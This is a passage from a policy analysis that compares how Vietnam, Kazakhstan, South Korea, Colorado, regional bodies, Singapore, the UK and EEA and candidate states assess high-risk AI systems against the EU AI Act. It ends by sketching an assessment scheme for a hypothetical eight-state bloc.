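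Other parts of the law do address such harm. Article 6 requires all AI systems to be fair and non-discriminatory, and Article 17 bans some systems, including those that sort people by biometric data to discriminate against them. But the general principle in Article 6 does not require anyone to measure error rates, and a system's classification does not depend on whether it treats people fairly.

### Vietnam's six compulsory certificates

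Under Article 13 of the translation in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), every high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before use and again after significant changes. The prime minister's list decides who does the assessment. Six of the 46 systems need a certificate from a registered or recognised conformity assessment organisation:

- Four are government systems for ethnic and religious affairs. They decide who benefits from ethnic policies, stop payments on suspicion of fraud, distribute budget money, or classify people by ethnicity or religion for administrative purposes.
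- One is a surgical robot that treats a patient on a doctor's order without asking a professional to confirm each adjustment.
- One identifies people by biometrics on a large scale for civil cases brought in the public interest.

Providers of the other 40 may assess their systems themselves or hire an outside body. These include all 31 transport systems, even those that keep aircraft apart without a controller's approval. This is less lax than it looks for aviation, which has its own certification rules that the EU also relies on.

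Vietnam is stricter than the EU about some software used to decide who is eligible for public benefits. In the EU, the provider assesses such software itself, through internal control. In Vietnam, the provider needs a certificate if the software makes final decisions under an ethnic policy, but may assess the software itself if it only scores applications and an official decides.

The boundary is less clear for surgical robots. One entry covers robots that take part in surgery, including fully autonomous ones, and allows self-assessment. The next covers robots that carry out treatment without confirmation of each adjustment, and requires a certificate. A robot that removes a gallbladder by itself seems to fit both, and its maker has an obvious reason to prefer the entry that allows self-assessment.

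Vietnam's assessment steps resemble the EU's. According to VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026), the provider classifies the system, prepares the technical documentation, completes the assessment and publishes the result on a national portal. After release, the provider must keep monitoring the risks, and the system is reassessed after an incident or a significant change to its functions or data sources. Publication could make Vietnam's scheme more open than the EU's for systems that their providers assess alone. The portal is also meant to show penalties.

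In May 2026, however, VCI Legal found it unclear which organisations were licensed to carry out assessments. The portal had not opened by early June, and the government had not announced another way to file notifications, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). Both problems matter because systems already in use must comply before 1 March 2027, or before 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Vietnam's first compulsory certificates could therefore be due nine months before the EU's rules for Annex III systems apply.

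These fixed deadlines for older systems are also stricter than the EU's grace period, which for most systems has no end date.

### What the assessors examine

A Vietnamese assessment covers roughly the same subjects as Articles 9 to 15 of the EU Act, but in much less detail. Providers must manage risks, ensure data quality "within technical capacity", keep documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can intervene. The implementing decree also requires them to demonstrate accuracy, according to Digital Policy Alert. Like the EU Act, the law itself does not set minimum scores that a system must reach to pass.

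The larger difference is that Vietnam's law, unlike the EU Act, gives a certifier no right to examine the training data or the model. It protects source code, detailed algorithms and parameters when a provider explains its system to the authorities, though inspectors can obtain training data when they investigate a violation or an incident. Unless later rules give certifiers the same power, they may have to rely on the documentation the provider chooses to share. An assessor of the surgical robot could then read that it had passed 5,000 simulated operations but be unable to check whether those simulations resembled its training data.

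In Kazakhstan, audits serve mainly to get high-risk AI systems onto the lists of trusted systems that government agencies publish for their sectors. Owners who want a system listed must have it audited, but AIPPI's *Kazakhstan Adopts its First AI Law* describes participation as optional. Qualified auditors work under a contract with the client and the general rules for auditing information systems (Legal 500), so the owner presumably chooses and pays the auditor, as providers do in the EU.

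Audits may be mandatory for some owners. Khamidullina, writing for the legal publisher Chambers, reads the law as requiring an audit for high-risk systems that are part of critical information and communications infrastructure. The AI law's own articles on audits mention only the trusted lists, but they do subject critical systems to the information security rules for state systems, and the duty could come from those rules.

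Article 20 adds two subjects to the ordinary audit of an information system. The auditor examines the quality and lawful use of the training data, and looks for functions that the law bans. The article does not require the auditor to measure how often the system is wrong, or whether it is wrong more often for some groups, so a trusted system could be secure and lawfully trained but inaccurate.

### What happens to companies that do not comply

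In South Korea, a company that develops high-impact AI must try to obtain verification or certification, but it can sell the system without either. Public bodies must give certified products priority when they use high-impact AI, so a firm that sells to schools or ministries has a much stronger commercial reason to apply than one that sells only to private employers.

The fines are small, and the government planned a guidance period before imposing any. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* quotes the government's aim of "minimum necessary regulation". *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argued that the draft decree of September 2025 delayed the law's effects and narrowed its reach so far that its regulatory side became largely symbolic. That is somewhat overstated,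 because the ministry can order a company to correct or suspend a breach, and losing a product for three months could cost far more than 30 million won. The criticism is fair for certification, which is voluntary, so a company cannot be fined for not obtaining it.

Vietnam relies more on liability. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone has followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim and can seek repayment from the provider or developer. A hospital that buys a surgical robot therefore has a financial reason to ask for an outside assessment, even where the law allows the provider to do its own. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured patient would instead claim from the manufacturer and have to prove a defect.

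Colorado's 2024 text uses a legal incentive instead of a certificate. A deployer that follows the act's procedures, including a risk management programme and yearly impact assessments, is presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general shows otherwise. The programme can follow ISO/IEC 42001 or the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute. The European Commission has rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for compliance with Article 17 of the EU AI Act, so certification to that standard would help a company more in Colorado than in the EU.

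### Regional and international instruments

Of the three main instruments outside the EU, only the Council of Europe's convention can bind anyone, and none provides for certification.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024 and added a volume on generative AI a year later. The guide is voluntary and addresses companies directly. It recommends, for example, that they base the level of human supervision on how likely and how severe harm would be, and it includes a risk assessment template. Companies fill in the template themselves, and nobody is required to read their answers. The guide did not stop Vietnam, an ASEAN member, from going further.

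The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, calls on governments to adapt existing laws, close gaps, and build up institutions, skills and computing infrastructure. It is a policy document and creates no duties for companies. It sets up no body that could assess an AI system or recognise an assessor.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by members of the organisation, and then binds only the states that have ratified it. Those states must ensure that AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are identified, assessed and reduced. This duty covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each state may apply the convention's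 rules or deal with the risks in another way. The treaty does not specify who carries out an assessment, so a state could accept self-assessment for every system.

The organisation's assessment method, called HUDERIA, is not binding either. It has four parts, which a benefits office that wanted software to detect fraud might carry out like this:

1. **Risk analysis of the context.** The office examines what the software does, where it will be used and whose rights it could affect, and decides whether a full assessment is worthwhile.
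2. **Involvement of the people affected.** It asks claimants and welfare advisers what would happen to a family whose payments stopped by mistake.
3. **Assessment of risks and impacts.** It estimates how serious each harm would be, how many people it would reach, whether it could be undone and how likely it is.
4. **Mitigation plan.** It might decide that no payment stops until an official has spoken to the claimant, and set a date to review the results.

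HUDERIA takes more account of affected people than Annex VII, which does not require a notified body to speak to any of them. But HUDERIA gives outsiders weaker evidence, because the benefits office judges its own plan and claimants receive no independent statement that the software meets any particular requirement.

### Singapore and the United Kingdom: voluntary assurance

Singapore and the United Kingdom want companies to have their AI systems tested but do not generally require it. The British government calls this "assurance", meaning any process that measures and communicates how trustworthy a system is.

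Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 and made the software open source in 2023. The framework covers 11 principles, including fairness, safety and human oversight. A company runs technical tests on its own computers, answers questions about its procedures, and gets a report it can show to customers. The original toolkit was designed for relatively simple models that sort cases into classes or predict a number, so it would suit a basic version of the CV screener. The government later added tools for testing generative AI.

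AI Verify deliberately sets no ethical standards, and passing its tests does not guarantee that a system is safe or unbiased. Its report could show that the screener selects older applicants at little more than half the rate of younger ones, but it would not state whether an employer should accept this difference.

Singapore's government says it keeps testing voluntary because the technology changes quickly and it wants to learn from real tests before it sets rules. It expects shared tests to build trust without discouraging companies from using AI. It also wants companies to be able to use their results abroad, and has mapped AI Verify to the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. In a 2025 pilot, it paired 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. This gave the testers some of the practical experience that Europe's notified bodies lack for most Annex III uses.

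In 2023 the British government chose, as its general approach, to let existing regulators apply common principles in their own fields, because it feared that a rigid law would hold back innovation and soon be out of date. It also sees assurance as an industry worth promoting. In 2024 it counted 524 firms in the British AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion a year, and estimated that the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035.

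In its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the UK government considered certifying individual assessors, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms. It concluded that the field first needed agreed standards and skills. It therefore planned an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a group of experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and describe the skills assessors need.

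This order makes some sense, because accreditation means little if nobody agrees on what a competent assessor does. The EU is now designating notified bodies while most of its standards are still drafts. But under a voluntary scheme, a company that suspects its recruitment software is biased can decide not to have it tested. The dirtiest factories in Gujarat seem to have avoided even compulsory audits. Customers can put pressure on the software company by asking for a report, but rejected job applicants don't have that leverage because they aren't its customers.

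In both countries, medical device law can still require an outside assessment of AI that is part of a medical device, such as the tumour-detection software.

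## How closely can a regional standard follow the EU model?

Countries outside the EU can follow its model in three ways. The closest is to apply EU law itself. The next is to write equivalent rules and agree with the EU to recognise certificates. The loosest is to borrow the criteria without requiring anyone to assess a system. Certificates from testing companies outside the EU count in the EU only under the first two.

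### Applying EU law itself

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are not EU members but take part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). New EU market laws reach them through decisions of a joint committee, as the Norwegian Government's *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* explains. Once the committee has added the AI Act to the EEA Agreement and Norway has passed its own law, a Norwegian testing company could become a notified body on the same terms as a German one.

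This can take years. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) reported that, on 8 April 2026, 595 EU acts were waiting. For 381 of them, the EU compliance date had passed at least six months earlier.

Norway wanted its AI law to apply from late summer 2026. Estep (2026) reported in *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* that the minister now hoped to present a bill in spring 2027, depending on negotiations with the EU. On 30 October the government opened another consultation, this time on the Digital Omnibus. Teige (2026) pointed out in *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* that Norway had no vote on those amendments.

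Norwegian companies can still fall under the EU's rules during the delay. BAHR's *The EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide for asset managers, notes that the Act covers companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it. From December 2027, a CV screener run in Oslo would therefore have to meet the requirements if it ranked applicants for a job in Stockholm, but not for a job in Bergen until Norway's own law applied.

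The EEA Agreement also covers only part of the Act. Norway's data protection authority recommended adopting the rest so that people would have equal protection, according to MLex's *Norway’s DPA proposes stronger safeguards in AI Law, ban on biometric recognition* (2025).

Candidates for EU membership have to align their laws with EU law before they join. In 2025, the European Commission told Serbia to align with the AI Act, among other laws, according to the news site EUpravo zato. Serbia must also adopt an AI law by the end of 2026 to receive certain EU funds, but in October it had only a working draft, according to Vreme's *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri*.

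Ana Toskić Cvetinović of Partners Serbia told the magazine that the draft looked almost copied from the Act but lacked independent supervision and some guarantees of rights. The government would appoint the director of the new AI agency and approve its budget. Such an agency might hesitate to order the police to switch off a face recognition system, even if the draft's articles on accuracy closely matched the EU's.

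### Recognising each other's certificates

A notified body must normally be established in an EU member state. Article 39, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, lets bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU do the same work if they meet the requirements of Article 31 or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

The EU already has mutual recognition agreements for product testing with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States, according to the European Commission's *Results of the EU Survey on Conformity Assessment*. Each side keeps its own rules, but a New Zealand body, for example, can check a product against EU law, and the EU accepts the result without a second assessment.

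The EU's mutual recognition agreements cover only certain products. An OECD list includes medical devices and machinery for New Zealand, but not for Japan. In the agreement with the United States, the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*, each sector's annex may set out the relevant legislation, products and approved bodies. An agreement built this way would probably not cover the AI Act's requirements until both sides had added them.

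Recognition can also lapse when the rules change. *MRA Switzerland*, a page from the Swiss economic affairs office (SECO), links to a list of Swiss bodies that the EU recognises under a mutual recognition agreement. In 2021, during a wider dispute, the EU did not update the agreement to cover its new medical device rules, and it stopped accepting Swiss certificates for these devices.

Ukraine is negotiating a closer type of agreement, which requires its product rules to be identical to the EU's, according to the Ministry of Economy of Ukraine's *Agreement on Conformity Assessment and Acceptance of Industrial Products* (2023). It would initially cover only machinery, low-voltage equipment and electromagnetic compatibility. *One step closer to the European market for Ukrainian manufacturers*, an article by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that European experts carried out eight preparatory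 missions from October 2020. They examined more than 100 Ukrainian legal acts and how over 60 authorities and testing facilities applied them.

The Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, passed another law on accreditation in April 2026. The economy ministry expects the agreement to start in 2027, according to Komersant's *“Industrial visa-free travel” for Ukraine*. That would be about seven years after the first mission, and the agreement covers sectors where tests are much better established than they are for AI.

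A recognition agreement would change little for most uses in Annex III, because the EU requires no outside certificate for them. A company in Nairobi that sells a CV screener in France can do its own assessment of the screener, just as a French company can. Recognition would help mainly with biometric systems and with products that need a notified body.

On a strict reading, a laboratory outside the EU could not work for a notified body even as a subcontractor. Article 33 allows subcontracting if the provider agrees and the notified body takes full responsibility, but the subcontractor must also meet the requirements of Article 31, the first of which is to be established in a member state.

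### Borrowing the criteria

A bloc can also publish the EU's criteria as advice, much as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations did with its own voluntary guide. This costs little and needs no assessors, but providers can ignore the advice.

Governments can make criteria borrowed from the EU binding on their own suppliers by making them a condition of purchase. A health ministry could refuse to buy tumour-detection software unless the supplier provided error rates for local patients and let the ministry repeat the test. The ministry would need a contract and a competent laboratory, but no AI law. Private employers and football clubs could still buy systems that didn't meet the criteria.

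### What each part of the scheme needs

Half of the EU's risk list depends on product laws that require an outside assessment, so the list is harder to copy than it looks. In a bloc without such laws, no product would qualify under that half, and the bloc would do better to name the dangerous products directly. The other half, a list of sensitive uses, needs local additions, such as software that allocates irrigation water or decides who owns a piece of land.

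The criteria in Articles 9 to 15 are the easiest part of the EU model to adopt elsewhere, because requirements to test a system, keep logs and let a person override the output make sense anywhere. But "appropriate" accuracy would be just as vague in a regional standard, so somebody in the regional bloc has to decide what it means.

Adopting European standards raises a copyright problem. The copyright notice in CEN-CENELEC's report on conformity assessment reserves the rights worldwide for the organisations' members, which include the national standards bodies of Norway, Serbia, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. A bloc with no members in CEN or CENELEC would need a licence to publish EN 18286 as its own standard. The EU court ruling that gives people free access to harmonised standards does not allow a foreign standards body to republish them.

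International standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 are easier to adopt, although the Commission found this one unsuitable for Article 17. The law should also name the edition of any standard it adopts. Otherwise a new edition could change what companies must do without any decision by the bloc.

The presumption of conformity does not carry over, because it holds only under EU law. A bloc that wants the same effect needs its own official list of standards and someone competent to review each standard before it goes on the list.

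Accreditation already has an international structure. Accreditation bodies follow ISO/IEC 17011 and examine one another under recognition agreements that the international associations ILAC and IAF set up. If the bloc's accreditation bodies have signed these agreements, a local laboratory's test report is more credible abroad, but the agreements do not oblige the Commission to treat that laboratory as a notified body. They also cover broad activities such as testing or product certification, so an accreditor can be fully recognised without having anyone who understands neural networks.

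**Market surveillance** requires a way to reach providers abroad. The EU Act makes foreign providers of high-risk systems appoint an authorised representative in the EU, whom the authorities can contact. If a small country copied this rule, providers might leave its market rather than comply. Eight countries acting together have more leverage, provided that an order to withdraw a system in one of them applies in all.

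**Courts and a charter of rights** are the hardest parts of the EU model to copy. The Act refers to the rights in the EU's Charter, and its definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If a country copies those words but has no law against discrimination in hiring, the provider of a biased CV screener would not have to report the bias. The bloc's law should refer to rights that its own courts enforce, or list the harms it covers, such as wrongful arrest or the loss of benefits.

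An exemption copied from the AI Act can have a different effect outside the EU. The EU leaves defence out of the Act partly because its member states regulate national security themselves. Toskić Cvetinović objects that Serbia's draft copies this exemption even though Serbia is not a member state and has no other level of government to leave the matter to. With the exemption in place, Serbia would need a separate law to regulate military AI.

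### Why the test data must be local

Even if two regions apply the same criteria to the same software, the results can differ. Suppose the stadium system wrongly matches one comparison in 2 million for people in group A and one in 250,000 for people in group B. Researchers have measured a similar gap, about eightfold, between ethnic groups. At a European club where 90% of the visitors belong to group A and the rest to group B, the average is 0.85 false matches per million comparisons. With 40,000 visitors and 500 names on the list, the club gets about 17 false alerts per game.

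At a club in another region, 90% of the visitors belong to group B. The average rises to 3.65 per million, and the same software with the same threshold produces 73 false alerts. The actual number could be higher, because the people on the banned list would probably also be in group B, and faces from the same group are easier to confuse.

Other systems have similar problems. Old tuberculosis scars can look like tumours on a chest X-ray, so software tested where tuberculosis is rare may raise many false alarms where it is common. A CV screener tested in Germany may be unable to rank a Kenyan school certificate. German testers may also never have checked it for bias between castes or language groups, because they had no reason to.

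Under Article 42 of the Act, a system is presumed to meet the corresponding data requirement if it was trained and tested on data that reflect the geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting of its intended use. A provider that tested a system only in Europe could not fairly claim the same presumption when selling it in West Africa.

A bloc could accept an EU notified body's findings on the provider's procedures and repeat only the error-rate tests. The audit of the provider's organisation mostly covers these procedures, which are the same wherever the buyer is.

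Countries can share the cost of these tests by building one collection of photographs. Testers need photographs of 776 people to make about 300,000 comparisons within one group. If eight countries each tested five groups separately, they would need about 31,000 people. If many of those groups live on both sides of a border, so that only 12 are distinct, a shared collection would need about 9,300. The bloc would have to protect the photographs under strict data protection rules and keep them from providers, who could otherwise tune their systems to the test.

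### Will EU rules spread anyway?

A bloc might not need to copy the AI Act if companies followed it worldwide. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called the EU's power to shape rules elsewhere the "Brussels Effect" in 2012. EU rules can spread when companies apply them everywhere to avoid making several versions of a product, or when other governments copy them. According to Bradford, the first route requires a large market, capable regulators, strict rules, consumers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and products that are expensive to split into different versions.

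Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this theory to the proposed AI Act in 2022 and expected both effects for parts of the law. They considered a market effect particularly likely among large American technology companies that sell high-risk systems. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution argued in the same year that the effect would be more limited, strong for AI in internationally traded products and on global platforms but weak for software built for one country's employers or public services.

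Software is easy to split into versions, which supports Engler. The stadium company would write its technical documentation once and could give it to any customer. But by changing a setting, it could require two stewards to confirm an alert in Munich and only one in Nairobi. Visitors in Nairobi would then benefit from the company's better testing but not from the second check.

Marco Almada and Anca Radu raised a different objection in 2024, warning that the Act, as a product-safety law, could spread technical requirements without the EU's protection of fundamental rights. The Serbian draft is consistent with their warning.

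The foreign laws passed so far suggest that countries adopt the EU's terminology more readily than its procedures, so a bloc that wants independent assessments will have to require them itself.

### Arguments for and against close alignment

Market access is the most common argument for following the EU closely. *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?*, published by ECIPE, a think tank that favours free trade, cites a survey of more than 8,000 EU exporters, who reported over 2,300 problems with conformity assessment abroad. More than 90% of these problems were at least partly procedural. Mutual recognition is designed to remove such obstacles, but the survey concerned goods, and the benefit depends on obtaining an agreement.

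One audit for many markets would also save assessors' time. Repeating a 60-day assessment in eight countries would take 480 days, while a single assessment plus ten days of local tests in each country would take 140. Even without the EU, the eight countries can save this time by recognising one another's certificates.

The EU's text is useful to small ministries because it already contains definitions, rules on what a technical file must contain, and appeal rights that would take years to draft. Using the same format for technical documentation also helps foreign providers and local providers that want to export.

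Critics of close alignment worry about cost. Computer Weekly's *EU regulation sharpens fear of Norwegian AI exodus* reports that fear of the EU rules is already speeding up AI firms' departure from Norway. A company that left would still have to follow the rules if it kept selling in the EU, but the cost could discourage new firms that serve only the home market. A poorer bloc would also have to take its AI specialists from hospitals, universities and companies that need them.

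Priorities may also differ. A country where a few doctors serve a million people might accept tumour-detection software that performs slightly worse than a European radiologist, because the alternative is no examination. It might be much stricter about software that identifies people by ethnicity.

A regional standard based on the EU model would also be copying a text that is still changing. The EU amended and postponed its high-risk rules before anyone had applied them. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. If Raposo is right, more amendments are likely.

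A bloc that copied the 2024 text of the EU Act would now have an outdated version. If its law instead referred to the Act "as amended", the EU could change the bloc's rules without asking it. Norway accepts something close to this in return for access to the single market, but a bloc that gets no such access has little reason to.

Close alignment therefore seems worthwhile for products that already need a notified body and that the bloc exports to the EU. For software used mainly at home, the bloc can take the EU's criteria and file format but should decide for itself which systems need an outside assessment.

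### A design for eight states

Suppose a bloc of eight states has two accreditation bodies and no AI assessors. It has a common court but no charter of rights. The figures below are invented.

The bloc can adopt several rules at once, because they do not depend on assessors:

- the criteria of Articles 9 to 15, with Annex IV as the format for the file
- its own list of high-risk uses and products, which ministers can amend
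- a public register, including systems whose providers consider them exempt
- a local representative for every foreign provider
- reporting of incidents, with the harms listed in the law
- the power to demand files, test systems and withdraw them in all eight states

A region that follows the EU model should leave out the presumption of conformity until it has standards it has reviewed. For a few uses, such as face recognition by the police, the law itself could set a maximum error rate, which would give assessors a definite limit to test against.

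While providers fill the register, the bloc trains ten assessors from its medical device regulators, measurement institutes and universities. Hiring experienced assessors from Europe would be difficult because nobody there has yet carried out a compulsory assessment under the AI Act. The two accreditation bodies serve all eight states and share a panel of AI experts. Before accrediting a team, they could give it several systems with planted faults and see how many it finds.

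The bloc needs at least two assessment bodies, with five assessors each. In the EU, if a notified body closes, its certificates can remain valid for nine months, but only if another body takes them over. If the bloc had only one body and it closed, all the certificates would lapse because no other body could take them over. Two bodies can also repeat each other's measurements.

One regional authority should designate both bodies. If each state designated them separately, providers could look for a certifier in the state with the laxest authority. Article 37 of the EU AI Act guards against this by letting the Commission investigate a notified body and withdraw its designation if the member state fails to act.

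After a year, the register contains 400 high-risk systems. Ten assessors working 200 days a year have 8,000 working days over four years. If a full assessment with surveillance takes 100 days, they can assess only 80 of the 400 systems in that time, so the bloc has to choose which ones to assess.

| Systems | Number | Type of check | Days over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face identification by police and border authorities | 12 | Full assessment, 100 days each | 1,200 |
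| Decisions on public benefits | 20 | Full assessment, 100 days each | 2,000 |
| AI in medical devices with an EU certificate | 48 | Local tests and surveillance, 40 days each | 1,920 |
| Hiring, credit scoring, exams and other uses | 320 | Self-assessment, with 100 random checks of 20 days | 2,000 |
| Repeat tests, changed systems and appeals | – | Reserve | 880 |

Police and benefit systems come first because people cannot choose another police force or benefits office, and a mistake can take away their freedom or income. The state also buys these systems, so it has reason to overlook their faults. The regional authority should therefore assign assessors from a different state and pay them from a common fund. Medical devices come next, since a local test takes relatively few days and adds a lot of information.

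The drawback of this order is that hiring software, which may affect far more people, gets only random checks. Over four years, each system has a 31% chance of being selected. If a check finds a serious fault 60% of the time, a provider with a faulty system has about a 19% chance of being caught. The authority can improve the odds by choosing some systems based on complaints and by publishing the results.

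The initial work on the first three groups takes 2,880 assessor-days (60 for each full assessment and 20 for each set of local tests), or about a year and a half if the assessors do nothing else. A deadline two years after they finish training would leave some time for surveillance and delays. Unlike the EU, the bloc should also apply the deadline to systems already in use. If too few assessors qualify, it can postpone work on the medical devices, which are already certified elsewhere.

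The bloc could then extend compulsory assessment to hiring and credit scoring, perhaps starting with an audit of the provider's organisation and a bias test instead of a full assessment. By 2030 it will also be able to see from the EU's first results whether internal control has missed serious faults there.

The bloc should not promise its companies that these certificates will give them access to the EU market. It could ask for an agreement under Article 39 once its assessors have a few years of published results, and could start with medical devices if it exports them. Ukraine's experience suggests the negotiations and checks could take most of a decade.
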